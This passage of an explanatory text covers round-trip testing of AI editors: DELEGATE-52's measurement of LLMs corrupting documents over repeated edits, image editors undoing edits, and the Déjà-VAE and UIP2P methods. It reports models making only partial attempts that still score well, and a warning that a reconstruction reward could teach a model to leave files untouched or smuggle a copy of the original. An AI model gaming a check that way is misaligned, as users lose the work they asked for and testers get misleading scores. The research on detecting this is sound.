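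Dependent edits are harder for most editors. In *ComplexBench-Edit* (2025), the open editor Step1X-Edit scored between 30 and 33 on sets of independent edits, 20 when one edit depended on another, and 6 on chains of three edits.

These comparisons are not quite metamorphic tests, because each marks the two results separately and then compares the marks, so two different pictures with the same mark count as a tie. Comparing one request with several steps also mixes the effect of splitting the request with the damage each extra pass through an editor can do. *A* then *B* and *B* then *A* take the same number of passes, so comparing them isolates the effect of order.

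### The order of two edits

Aoshima and Matsubara did compare the two orders directly, but with an older kind of editor that doesn't take written instructions. It edits a face by changing *z*, the list of numbers from which a generator like PULSE's StyleGAN makes the face.

In the simplest method, each attribute has a fixed direction. Making someone look older adds one list of numbers, *a*, and turning the head adds another, *b*. Since

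*z* + *a* + *b* = *z* + *b* + *a*,

order cannot matter. A method called WarpedGANSpace follows curved paths instead, and the direction of each path depends on the current value of *z*. After the first edit, the second starts from a different place and may head in a different direction, so the two orders can end in different faces. Aoshima and Matsubara's own method also follows curved paths but makes the order irrelevant. A reversible network *f* first maps *z* to a space where the paths are straight. The program adds the changes there and maps the result back:

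*z*′ = *f*⁻¹(*f*(*z*) + *a* + *b*).

They applied three pairs of edits, such as age and gender, in both orders and measured how much the attribute scores of the resulting faces differed. The difference was at most 0.15% with fixed directions and at most 0.62% with their own method, which they attribute to rounding and other numerical errors. With WarpedGANSpace it ranged from 1.3% to 11.4%.

But the method with fixed directions was far from faithful. When it changed someone's fringe, the age score moved 1.75 times as much as the fringe score. It still passed the order test almost perfectly because it made the same unwanted change in either order.

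No comparable test seems to exist for editors that follow written instructions, although it would be easy to run. A tester could ask for a hat and then a scarf, then start again from the original picture and ask for the scarf first. Each order needs several runs, because order matters only if pictures made in different orders differ more than pictures made in the same order.

For the comparison, the tester could use a measure from EdiVal-Agent, which finds the objects in a picture, excludes those the instructions mention, and compares the background and the remaining objects with the original. The score is the average of the background's similarity and the mean similarity of the remaining objects, so a change to a small object still counts when a large wall fills most of the picture. The same calculation could compare the two edited pictures, though the hat and scarf would need a separate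 check.

### When the order should matter

Some differences between the two orders are correct. If the instructions are "make the photo black and white" and "give her a red scarf", adding the scarf first turns it grey, while adding it second leaves it red in an otherwise grey photograph. A tester who expected identical pictures would raise a false alarm. The combined request has no single right answer, because the user could want either picture.

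Other edits make sense in only one order. Yang and colleagues have a sequence that adds a ball of yarn and then colours it red, which they merge into "add a red ball of yarn". The yarn can't be coloured before it is added. Zeng and colleagues use instructions such as "Add a book where the chair originally was", which depend on an earlier step that moved or removed the chair. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) calls independent instructions parallel and dependent ones sequential. Only parallel instructions should go into an order test. In photographs, the distinction is not always clear. Adding a lamp and adding a vase look independent, but the lamp should light the vase and cast its shadow. An editor therefore has to account for the lamp's light when it adds the vase second, or change the vase's appearance when it adds the lamp second.

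## Document editing by language models: the DELEGATE-52 experiment

Edits to a document also accumulate, often without anyone rereading the whole file between requests. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026), Philippe Laban, Tobias Schnabel and Jennifer Neville of Microsoft Research studied the damage this can do. They gave 19 language models long series of edits, each followed by an instruction to undo it, and measured how much of the original remained. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, is named after the 52 professional domains it covers.

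### A ledger, split and merged

The domains range from accounting ledgers, recipes and subtitles to crystallography files, weaving patterns and Python programs. Each has a standard text format that a program can read. The benchmark contains 310 real documents from the internet, about six per domain, each 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it doesn't need, like those an ordinary office folder might contain.

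Each document comes with several pairs of instructions, 2,125 pairs in all. One document is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. In one pair, the forward instruction is to split the ledger into a file for each expense category, and the backward instruction is to merge the files into one ledger sorted by date. Other instructions for this ledger include converting the amounts to euros.

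The model carries out every step in a new session. It sees only the current files and the instruction, and the wording gives no hint that somebody will later ask for the opposite. The document that comes back from one round trip is the starting point for the next. If *x*₀ is the original and *p*ⱼ is the forward edit in round trip *j*, then

*x*ⱼ = E(E(*x*ⱼ₋₁, *p*ⱼ), *p*ⱼ⁻¹),

and the reconstruction score after *k* edits is

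RS@*k* = S(*x*₀, *x*ₖ⸝₂).

The main experiment chains ten round trips, or 20 edits. Most documents have fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so the model works through all of them in random order and then starts again. The pairs for a document must not depend on one another, so a perfect editor would restore the original whatever the order.

### Comparing meaning instead of wording

For each domain, Laban and colleagues wrote a parser, a program that turns the text into a structured list of its contents. The recipe parser extracts the ingredients with their amounts, the cooking steps and the tips. The similarity function compares two of these lists, weighting ingredients 40%, steps 40% and tips 20%. It treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as the same and ignores the order of the ingredients, but a change from 200 g to 800 g lowers the score a lot.

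The DELEGATE-52 researchers tested each parser by deleting parts of documents. If *K* of *N* blocks were missing, the score had to be no higher than 1 − *K*/*N*. This rule sets only a maximum score, so losing a tenth of a document can lower the score by more than 10 points. A score of 75 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a quarter of the content is wrong, although the paper describes its results that way.

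A small punctuation error could stop a parser from reading much of a file, so the software corrects common errors, such as extra spaces, before scoring. Laban and colleagues refined the parsers with output from GPT 5.2 and GPT 5 Mini, which might have made them slightly more tolerant of how OpenAI's models format text. Even with any such advantage, no OpenAI model ranked first.

### Scores after twenty edits

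All the scores below date from April 2026. The table shows eight of the 19 models, with 100 standing for a perfect reconstruction.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
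| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT 5 Nano | 30.3 | 11.4 | 10.0 |

The 19 models scored about 50 on average after 20 edits. The same five models led after two edits as after 20, so a single round trip gave a fair idea of which models were best, but a much poorer idea of how badly a document would end up. Laban and colleagues stress that a short test can mislead, because GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits and 16 points apart after 20, though that pair is something of an exception.

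The damage also slowed down. If GPT 5.4 had lost the same proportion of its score in every round trip as in the first, its final score would have been about 100 × 0.943¹⁰ ≈ 56 instead of 71.5. One likely reason for the slowdown is that the instructions start to repeat.

Laban and colleagues count a model as ready for a domain if it scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 domains, including chess games and library catalogues, but it scored below 55 on spreadsheets, job boards and playlists. On accounting ledgers, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 80 and 90, GPT 5.4 between 70 and 80, and Claude 4.6 Opus between 55 and 70. Each domain has only about six documents, so one ruined file can lower the domain's score a lot.

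Python was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models ready. GPT 5 Nano and GPT 4o were among them despite scoring below 55 in nearly every other domain, while o1 and o3 were not, though they scored much higher overall. GPT 5 Nano seems unlikely to be a more reliable Python editor than o3. The Python tasks may be easier than the others, or their parser may miss more errors. In either case, the result is weak evidence that a model can safely edit someone's code.

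The kind of document mattered in other domains too. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, files from science and engineering averaged 97.3 and everyday documents 89.9. Repetitive files tended to be restored more accurately than ordinary prose. Edits that split, merged or classified material were harder than edits to individual words, but the effect was small, and no type of operation had a correlation with the score as large as 0.1.

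### A few large errors

Individual documents mostly survived several round trips with little damage and then lost a lot in one, even though the averages fell steadily. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip a critical error.

| Model | Runs with a critical error by edit 2 (%) | By edit 20 (%) | Share of all lost points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5 | 38.1 | 86.3 |
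| Claude 4.6 Opus | 13.7 | 49.7 | 86.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 13.9 | 55.2 | 80.9 |
| GPT 4o | 77.2 | 96.4 | 95.7 |

For every model, critical errors accounted for at least 80% of the points lost. Gemini's final average of 80.9 poorly describes a typical document, because nearly two thirds of its runs had no critical error and much of the loss came from the others. With GPT 5.4, about one document in seven had a critical error in the first round trip.

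Stronger models made critical errors later and less often, but they didn't make fewer small ones. Smaller drops added up to about 6 points per run for GPT 5.4 and about 4 for GPT 4o. This comparison makes GPT 4o look better than it was, because its scores soon fell so low that they couldn't drop much further.

Errors of this kind are a reason to check after every edit. A person who keeps the last good version and tests each new one can undo a single edit when a test fails, instead of searching through 20 edits for the source of the damage.

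### Missing entries and wrong entries

Shorter files are a warning sign, so a user is more likely to notice a deletion than a plausible wrong entry. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues counted elements such as ledger entries or ingredients in 38 domains where the count was meaningful. If the original has *n* elements, the returned document has *m*, and the score on a scale from 0 to 1 is *s*, then

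coverage = min(*m*/*n*, 1), deletion = 1 − coverage, corruption = coverage − *s*.

For example, if a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 and scores 0.70, the deletion is 0.10 and the corruption is 0.20.

Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, where the rest was content that was present but wrong. A larger share of the stronger models' damage was therefore wrong content, which is harder to notice than missing content.

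The method relies on counts, so it can misclassify one kind of damage as the other. If a model drops ten of 100 entries and invents ten new ones, the count stays at 100 and the formula records no deletion. In a separate analysis, Laban and colleagues sorted failures by type. Deletion accounted for 28% of failures with Claude 4.6 Opus and 43% with GPT 4o. The difference between weak and strong models was in the same direction as with the count-based method, but much smaller.

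### Tools, longer files and irrelevant files

In the main experiment, the model had to write out every changed file in full, which gave it many chances to alter something by accident. A model with tools can instead run a short program that changes only the relevant lines. Laban and colleagues therefore built a simple harness, software that let four OpenAI models read, write and delete files and run Python code.

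All four models did worse with the tools, by an average of 6 points after 20 edits. The table gives the results for GPT 5.4, along with the effects of removing the irrelevant files and changing the length of the document. The length test used a separate set of documents, without irrelevant files.

| Condition | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| With tools | 89.2 | 68.3 |
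| Without irrelevant files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| Length test, 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| Length test, 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

With tools, the models made an average of 8 to 12 calls per edit and had two to five times as much text to read. They also made limited use of the tools for precise editing. The harness had no command for replacing a single passage, so a model had to write code for that or write out the whole file again. GPT 5.4 relied on code alone for 45% of its edits, and GPT 4.1 for only 10%. GPT 4.1 also lost more points from using the tools (9) than GPT 5.4 did (3).

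Irrelevant files did more harm after many edits than after a few. After two edits, removing them made little difference, and GPT 4.1 scored slightly better with them. After 20 edits, removing them raised the four models' scores by 3 to 8 points.

Document length also had a larger effect as edits accumulated. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. These estimates come from only five documents at each length. The results were uneven after two edits, when the 6,000-token files scored higher than the 1,000-token ones, but the trend was much clearer after 20.

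Laban and colleagues also extended the chain to 100 edits. GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7 and GPT 4.1's to 33.3, and most of the drop came in the first 50 edits.

### Repeating one edit and mixing several

Laban and colleagues tested whether the loss came from the variety of edits or from repetition alone by comparing the mixed series with ten round trips of the same edit. They used one document from each of 50 domains and tried each of its edits in turn.

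| Model | Mixed edits, after 20 | One edit repeated, after 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 66.9 | 87.1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT 5.1 | 56.8 | 77.4 |
| GPT 4.1 | 51.4 | 73.9 |

After one round trip, the two conditions gave nearly the same results, as expected, because no edit had been repeated yet. After ten, repeating the same edit had caused far less damage than the other condition.

Repeating the same edit can stop adding damage after the first round trip. In the price list from the beginning, if the editor rounds to whole dollars, the bookshelf comes back at €84.80 after the first trip. That converts to exactly $106, so every later trip returns €84.80 again. A different kind of edit might cause new losses, such as rounded weights or a dropped note.

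Ten different edits test a document editor better than the same edit repeated ten times. Repetition helps mainly when errors build up with each cycle, as they did in the tissue images that Huang and colleagues studied.

### Doing nothing, or only part of the job

A program that returned every file unchanged would score 100 on DELEGATE-52, 19 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a high score is meaningful only if the model attempted the edits.

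To check whether low scores came from steps where the model being tested hadn't attempted the task, Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to classify 12,409 steps. It judged that the model had attempted all or part of the task in 93.8% of them. In 3.0%, the model had returned the input unchanged, returned almost nothing, or produced unrelated content. Even in round trips that scored below 20, 82.3% of steps were genuine attempts, so the low scores mostly came from attempts that failed.

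These figures measure only effort, because the judge did not have to decide whether the result was correct. Laban and colleagues considered effort easier to judge than the quality of an edit, but they give no figures for how well the judge agreed with people. GPT 5.4 was also one of the 19 models under test. The sample included similar numbers of steps from several score ranges where possible, so the percentages don't directly give the rates in the main experiment.

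Partial attempts, in which the model carries out only part of the instruction, are more common than idle ones. The judge classified 16.7% of steps as partial. Suppose a user asks for the ledger to be split into six files, one per category, and the model makes a file for travel and leaves everything else together. Merging two files is easier than merging six, so the round trip may restore the document perfectly even though the model didn't make the split the user asked for. Even in round trips that scored 98 or more, 9.5% of steps were partial. Laban and colleagues accept that their scores may slightly overstate the models' abilities for this reason.

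The design of DELEGATE-52 closed some loopholes in advance. A forward edit could not consist only of adding material, because a model could undo it by deleting the addition. In the tool experiment, the harness also did not let a model finish until it had written a file or run some code, but a model could satisfy that rule by writing out the same text again.

The problem would be more serious in training. Laban and colleagues suggest using the benchmark to train models, but warn that a reward for good reconstruction could teach a model to leave files alone or attach a copy of the original, which would serve the same purpose as CycleGAN's faint signal. They suggest combining the reconstruction score with a separate reward for following the instruction, and a tester could do the same. For the ledger, a simple program could check that there is one file per category, with the right entries in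 each.

### Errors that disappear on the way back

A round trip reveals a mistake in the forward edit only if the mistake survives the backward edit. Laban and colleagues set out two conditions for this. Different edited documents should lead back to different results, and the backward edit should almost never make an error that exactly cancels an earlier one. They consider the conditions reasonable because language models are partly random and their errors don't cancel systematically.

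Their own ledger example shows how the first condition can fail. Suppose the model makes two mistakes when it splits the ledger.

| Original entry | Correct file | Model's version | After the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, train tickets, $64 | Travel | Travel, $64 | $64 |
| 5 March, pizza, $48 | Food | Travel, $48 | $48 |
| 9 March, desk, $135 | Equipment | Equipment, $153 | $153 |

The merged file still has the wrong price for the desk, which lowers the score. The pizza entry returns to its correct place because the merge sorts entries by date, regardless of which file they came from. But the travel file was wrong, and anyone who had used it to claim expenses would have claimed $48 too much. This round trip can't detect an entry in the wrong file if the model copied it unchanged, even though the main purpose of the request was to sort entries by category.

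The second condition is also doubtful, because the same model makes both edits and can repeat a misunderstanding when it reverses the first one, as the editor of the price list did with the office chair.

The backward edit can also use other information to repair a mistake. The model might have seen the document during training, since all the documents were public. Laban and colleagues avoided very famous ones for this reason, but a language model can memorize obscure files too. The irrelevant files might also contain a missing detail, so the researchers used a language model to look for such leaks, then changed or removed the material responsible. Often the model can repair the mistake from the document itself, for example by adding up the lines again to correct a damaged total. It may also use general knowledge of cakes to correct a forward edit that turned 200 g of butter into 800 g.

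Laban and colleagues report that inspecting low scores by hand consistently revealed real losses. That is good evidence against false alarms, but it doesn't show that errors survive, because a document whose errors vanished would score high. In their data, some damage seems to have been repaired. Gemini's score drops added up to 22.2 points per run on average, but its final loss was only 19.1 points, so later round trips must have recovered about 3 points. For GPT 5.4 the difference was about 4 points. Some of these recoveries may have happened only because the parser could read a rewritten file again.

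A direct test would be to plant known errors in the edited documents, run the backward edit, and count how many of the errors remain in the final version. Liu and colleagues similarly planted faults in Java programs. The DELEGATE-52 paper doesn't report such a test, so the share of forward errors that its scores miss is unknown.

A low score also doesn't show which edit went wrong. Someone could usually find out by reading the intermediate files. Using a second model for the merge could also help, but that model would still sort the pizza back into place.

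### Record-keeping files

If a model sorts the sections of a report alphabetically, the new version doesn't show their old order. Laban and colleagues make such an edit reversible by telling the model to save the old order in a separate file, such as "original_order.csv". They use this technique extensively.

Having the model keep a record for the backward edit widens the range of edits that round trips can test, but a failure can then come from an error in the record. Suppose the model sorts the report perfectly but lists two sections in the wrong order in the record. The backward edit follows the record and puts those sections in the wrong places, so the score falls, which is a false alarm for a user who only wanted the sorted report.

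A record can also hide a fault if it holds more than the order. If the model copied each section into it, the backward edit could restore paragraphs that the sorted report had lost. This would be like the private channel between CycleGAN's generators, but visible. A tester could open the file and delete everything except the section titles and their positions before asking for the backward edit.

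Laban and colleagues excluded some common requests from the benchmark: deletions, most changes of style, and requests with many good answers, such as making a recipe more appealing. The scores therefore measure precise restructuring and give little indication of how well a model can improve someone's prose without changing the facts.

### Parsers and model judges

Writing 52 parsers is a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues checked whether a general method would have done as well. They compared the parsers' scores for 9,851 returned documents with scores from several general measures. For one of these measures, GPT 5.4 rated each document from 0 to 100 on how closely its meaning matched the original's.

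GPT 5.4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the parsers' scores. ROUGE-L, a simple measure of how much wording two texts share in the same order, reached 0.62. Many of these documents were easy to score because they came back empty or much too short. Among the roughly 4,600 documents whose length was within 20% of the original, GPT 5.4's correlation fell to 0.47, and the measures of shared wording reached about 0.40.

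Measures of shared wording often gave too low a score to documents that had kept their meaning in a different format. GPT 5.4 tended to give too high a score to documents that looked right but contained serious errors, which is the worse failing when the aim is to detect content substitution.

"Too generous" here means more generous than the parsers, which the study used as its standard throughout. The correlation of 0.47 shows that the judge and the parsers often disagreed, but it doesn't show which was right, and the study has no human ratings to settle the question. The parsers are probably more reliable for amounts, dates and names, because they compare them one by one. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that a parser can miss things its programmer didn't think to include. Errors in those parts of the document don't lower the score.

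Someone testing only one kind of document needs one parser, not 52. For a price list or a ledger, a short program that extracts and compares the entries would probably catch more errors than a language model asked for an overall impression.

### Microsoft's clarification and later benchmarks

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published after the paper attracted attention, describes the benchmark as a stress test and a diagnostic tool. The notes put the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 edits, which matches the results of the five best models. They also point out that the study didn't measure whether the models completed their tasks or users were satisfied.

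Microsoft adds that the tool harness was simplified, and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks, specialised tools and human supervision. The caveat about the harness is fair, and the paper makes it too. But the clarification gives no scores for any commercial system, so it doesn't show how much these measures help.

Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that a better system can improve results. *LEDGER* (June 2026) presents an editing system that tracks how the parts of a document depend on one another. Six models averaged 76% on a measure of consistency with this system, compared with 56% when they worked with the full document, though the test was the developers' own.

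Two later benchmarks found that long or combined tasks are still difficult. *DocOps* (July 2026) reported that agents (models that use tools) performed substantially worse when they had to keep track of a document over many steps and preserve its structure. *WordEval* (November 2026) tested eight agents on edits in Microsoft Word. Many struggled even with single operations, and the strongest scored lower when a task combined several. The test documents were artificial, so the scores don't measure the error rate on real office documents.

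These results cannot be compared with the DELEGATE-52 scores because the tasks and measures differ. The DELEGATE-52 scores are also already dated. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7, and the March 2026 version of GPT 5.4 scored 71.5. Scores rose so much in those 16 months that the April figures are a poor guide to how much damage a newer model would do. The pizza in the travel file would still pass, however, because a better model performs the merge correctly and so removes the evidence of the error.

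## Image editors asked to undo, to copy and to repeat

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* also includes a small experiment with photographs. Laban and colleagues resized six public-domain pictures from Wikipedia to 512 × 512 pixels and wrote six or seven pairs of instructions for each. The forward edits include turning leaves to autumn colours, adding monsoon rain, replacing chicken with salmon and redrawing the picture in Van Gogh's style. The backward edits are meant to restore the original look, for example by making the leaves greener and more spring-like. Every prompt also included the instruction to "change as little as possible apart from what is explicitly requested".

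Nine image editors each went through ten round trips. A score of 100 stands for a perfect return.

| Editor | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 55.6 | 32.3 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.2 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 55.1 | 34.8 | 27.7 |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | 54.6 | 25.8 | 26.2 |
| FLUX.2 Klein 4B | 38.8 | 24.4 | 22.4 |
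| FLUX Kontext | 54.0 | 26.6 | 22.0 |
| GPT Image 1 | 30.3 | 19.6 | 20.9 |
| FLUX.2 Dev | 31.3 | 19.7 | 19.5 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 34.3 | 17.7 | 11.4 |

After one round trip no editor scored above 65, and after ten the best two scored about 30. Most of the drop came in the early edits. Gemini 3 Pro Image had fallen to 28.5 by the eighth edit and then hardly changed, perhaps because its score could not fall much further on this scale. The paper gives no score for two unrelated photographs, so it is hard to tell how much of the original remains in a picture that scores 30.

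Laban and colleagues add that image editors do worse after two edits than text models do after 20. That is true of the strongest text models, but 13 of the 19 text models finished below Gemini 3 Pro Image's score of 63.2. The text and image scores are also hardly comparable, because text is scored on things like ledger entries and ingredients, and images on pixels and colours.

### What the image score measures

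The similarity function combines three measures:

S = 0.5 · SSIM + 0.25 · H + 0.25 · max(0, 1 − 2.5 · RMSE).

SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows across the two pictures. H is the correlation between their colour histograms, which don't record position. RMSE is the root-mean-square difference between pixels at the same position, as a fraction of the full brightness range.

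Suppose an editor replaces the face of a bystander. The face covers a square of 51 × 51 pixels, about 1% of the picture, and the new pixels differ from the old ones by a third of the full range. The RMSE is about 0.033, which lowers the score by 2 points out of 100. If SSIM falls to zero in the windows that cover the face, the score drops by roughly another half a point. The histogram hardly changes. The picture scores about 97, as high as the mildest of the blurred and compressed copies that Laban and colleagues used to calibrate the scale.

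Suppose the editor leaves the people unchanged but redraws a lawn that fills half the picture, with different blades of grass. The new pattern doesn't line up with the old one, so SSIM can drop close to zero across that half. This lowers the score by about 25 points, though few viewers would notice the change. A score of 63 can therefore result from lost texture, a replaced object or some of each.

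Some of the low scores are probably false alarms. The photographs lack the record-keeping files that made many of the text edits reversible, so once salmon has replaced the chicken, the backward edit has to guess what the original chicken looked like.

### Drift from the code and drift from the editor

A request for no change avoids that problem because the editor doesn't have to add new content. *Déjà-VAE* (Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2026) used such requests to separate two sources of drift.

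Most leading editors work on a compressed code of the picture instead of its pixels. An encoder E turns the picture *x* into a code *z*, the editing model changes the code, and a decoder D turns the result back into a picture. Stable Diffusion 1.5 reduces the 192 colour values in a block of 8 × 8 pixels to 4 numbers, and the newer FLUX.2 reduces them to 32. Some detail disappears in the process, and encoding a decoded picture gives a slightly different code from the one that produced the picture. Someone who saves a result and uploads it for another edit repeats the loss.

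Libman and colleagues first encoded and decoded 179 pictures 25 times without the editing model. The table gives the accuracy in decibels and the final LPIPS distance, which compares an image-recognition network's internal responses to two pictures. An LPIPS of 0 means no difference.

| Encoder and decoder | After 5 cycles (dB) | After 25 cycles (dB) | LPIPS after 25 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 22.1 | 9.6 | 0.76 |
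| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Déjà-VAE | 28.1 | 27.5 | 0.07 |
| FLUX.2 | 29.9 | 15.0 | 0.76 |
| FLUX.2 with Déjà-VAE | 35.0 | 32.0 | 0.03 |

At 15 decibels, a typical pixel is off by about 45 of 255 brightness levels, although nobody had asked for an edit.

Déjà-VAE reduces this loss without retraining either network. It replaces them with modified versions, E′ and D′, that satisfy the condition

E′(D′(*z*)) = *z*.

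The method first looks for the patterns that vary least in small blocks of ordinary photographs, and reserves one for each number in the code. Let *x*₀ be the strengths of these reserved patterns in a picture, and *x*₁ everything else. The new encoder runs the old one on *x*₁ alone, which gives *t*(*x*₁), and then adds the reserved part multiplied by a constant *c*:

E′(*x*) = *c* · *x*₀ + *t*(*x*₁).

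The new decoder runs the old one, keeps *x*₁ from its output and sets the reserved part to

*x*₀ = (*z* − *t*(*x*₁)) / *c*.

Encoding the resulting picture gives *c* · (*z* − *t*(*x*₁)) / *c* + *t*(*x*₁) = *z*, the code it came from.

In effect, the decoder stores the coding error in patterns that photographs hardly use, and the encoder reads it back. The correction changes the picture by only 1.3 to 2 brightness levels, about as faint as CycleGAN's hidden signal, though here the designers added it on purpose. Rounding pixels to whole brightness levels disturbs it slightly, which is why the accuracy in the table still falls slowly. JPEG compression would presumably disturb it more. The first decoded picture can also differ from the original, because the condition only ensures that further cycles don't change that first decoded picture.

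### Fifty requests to change nothing

Libman and colleagues asked two editors, FLUX.2 klein and a version of Stable Diffusion 3, to keep an image unchanged ten times in a row, using 120 photographs and illustrations. Most of the damage came from the editing models rather than from repeatedly decoding and re-encoding the image. FLUX.2 klein's final pictures had an LPIPS distance of 0.41 from the originals, and the distance was still 0.34 when the researchers passed the encoded image from one turn to the next without decoding it. For the version of Stable Diffusion 3, the two figures were 0.48 and 0.47.

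To limit drift, Déjà-VAE compares the codes before and after each edit and separates their difference into coarse and fine patterns. It assumes that requested edits are strong and concentrated while drift is weak and spread out, so it undoes the small changes and keeps the large ones. The cut-off depends on how much fine-grained change the current edit caused and on a profile that the researchers measured once for each editor, usually from a series of requests to change nothing.

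A longer no-op test repeated the request "Keep the image as is." fifty times on 197 photographs. The table shows the results for FLUX.2 klein. A colour difference of roughly 2 is the smallest that most people notice.

| Version | LPIPS | Colour difference | Accuracy (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.730 | 43.5 | 9.2 |
| Stable code only | 0.705 | 40.7 | 10.8 |
| Filter only | 0.763 | 42.6 | 12.4 |
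| Stable code and filter | 0.082 | 10.6 | 19.9 |
| Filter, without decoding between turns | 0.030 | 3.7 | 30.2 |

Together, the filter and the stable code cut the LPIPS distance by almost 90%, but neither does much alone. The editor keeps drifting without the filter, and if the code isn't stable, the filter restores each picture to a reference that already contains new coding errors. Even with both, the colours shifted visibly. The shift was as large as with the earlier Emu Edit system's simpler filter, which restores pixels whose colour has barely changed.

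The test with ten no-change requests favours Déjà-VAE, because its filter's profile comes from the same kind of request, although on other pictures. In that test, Déjà-VAE reduced the LPIPS distance for FLUX.2 klein from 0.41 to 0.16. The improvement was smaller, from 0.48 to 0.31, in a harder test that alternated five edits with their undos.

EdiVal-Agent's automatic checks accepted both the edit and its undo in 89% of pairs for the unmodified editor and 87% with Déjà-VAE. The unmodified editor usually followed the instructions while the rest of the picture deteriorated, so checking only the requested change would have missed most of the damage.

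Requests for no change also degrade the image, for the same reason. In another experiment, FLUX.2 klein made ten cumulative edits, and the LPIPS distance of the background from the original reached 0.40. Adding three no-change requests after each edit raised it to 0.70, while the share of successful edits fell only slightly, from 66% to 64%. With Déjà-VAE, the background distance was 0.22 without the extra requests and 0.25 with them.

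### Ten objects pasted in and taken out

Libman and colleagues also built a test called PasteBench, which mixes generative edits with ordinary ones. A program pastes a cut-out object into a photograph, and the editor blends it in by matching the light and shadows. After ten objects, the editor removes them one at a time in reverse order. The result should match the original photograph except in the areas behind the objects, which the editor has to guess.

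Across 20 scenes, the unmodified FLUX.2 klein returned pictures with an accuracy of 13.7 decibels. Leaving out the areas around the pasted objects raised this only to 14.0, so the error was nearly as large in places the editor hadn't been asked to change. With Déjà-VAE, the accuracy was 22.1 decibels for the whole picture and 23.9 without those areas.

A model also counted how many of the ten objects were recognisable at the halfway point. The average was 8.80 with Déjà-VAE and 8.65 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. The model counted objects even if their colour, size, pose, style or position had changed, so a pasted dog that had turned into a different dog would still count.

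### Stable pictures of the wrong thing

The condition E′(D′(*z*)) = *z* holds for every code, including the code of a picture with the wrong face, so meeting it doesn't show that an edit is correct. If the editor swaps a face, Déjà-VAE keeps the new face almost unchanged through any number of saves and uploads. Kalal and colleagues had described the same problem with a tracker whose forward and backward paths agree by definition.

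The filter may not help with a swapped face either, because that is the kind of strong, concentrated change it keeps. In one PasteBench scene, the editor erased a car that belonged in the original photograph, and Emu Edit's filter did not restore it because the filter undoes only slight changes. Déjà-VAE kept the car in that scene, but its design does not rule out the same mistake elsewhere.

The filter can also suppress changes that the user wants. Libman and colleagues tried six edits that affect the whole picture, and the filter weakened all of them and almost completely reversed a change of style. A weaker edit is easier to undo, so a tester who relied on the round trip alone would count the weaker edit as an improvement.

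The comparison of older editors with and without Déjà-VAE over 25 rounds of editing also calls for caution. It measures how far each picture has drifted from the same method's first edited version, so a method can score well even if its first edit was wrong, as long as later versions stay close to it. For the editor MagicBrush, the LPIPS distance after 25 rounds was 0.79 without Déjà-VAE and 0.22 with it.

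### Editors trained to undo their own edits

Some developers have trained editors on the round trip itself, mainly to avoid having to collect before-and-after pictures of each edit. *UIP2P* (Simsar, Tonioni and colleagues, 2025) showed how to do this with ordinary captioned photographs. A language model writes an instruction, its inverse and a caption for the edited picture. For a photo of a tourist resting against a wall, the instruction is "give him a backpack" and the inverse is "remove his backpack". The editor uses the instruction to turn the source *x* into *y*, and then the inverse to turn *y* into *x̂*.

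There is no correct *y* to compare with, so Simsar and colleagues use CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers. The lists point in similar directions if the picture and caption match. Let *u* be the list for a picture and *v* the list for a caption, with *s* the original caption and *s*′ the edited one. The training loss has four terms:

L_direction = 1 − cos(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*x*), *v*(*s*′) − *v*(*s*))

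L_similarity = 1 − cos(*u*(*y*), *v*(*s*′))

L_attention = Σ ‖A_forward − A_backward‖₂

L_return = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖₂ + 1 − cos(*u*(*x*), *u*(*x̂*))

L_direction rewards a change in the picture that matches the change in the caption, and L_similarity rewards a result that fits the new caption. The A terms record which parts of the picture the network links to the words of the instruction, so L_attention encourages the two edits to work on the same areas. In the total, L_attention has a weight of 0.5 and the others have a weight of 1.

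An editor that changed nothing would bring L_return to zero, but L_direction and L_similarity would penalise it because an unchanged picture does not move towards the new caption.

Simsar and colleagues added the terms one at a time and compared the results with reference edits from a human-annotated collection. A lower pixel error is better.

| Version | Pixel error | CLIP similarity to reference | CLIP match with caption |
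|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix, trained on paired examples | 0.112 | 0.852 | 0.276 |
| Direction and return terms | 0.117 | 0.878 | 0.309 |
| Similarity term added | 0.089 | 0.906 | 0.301 |
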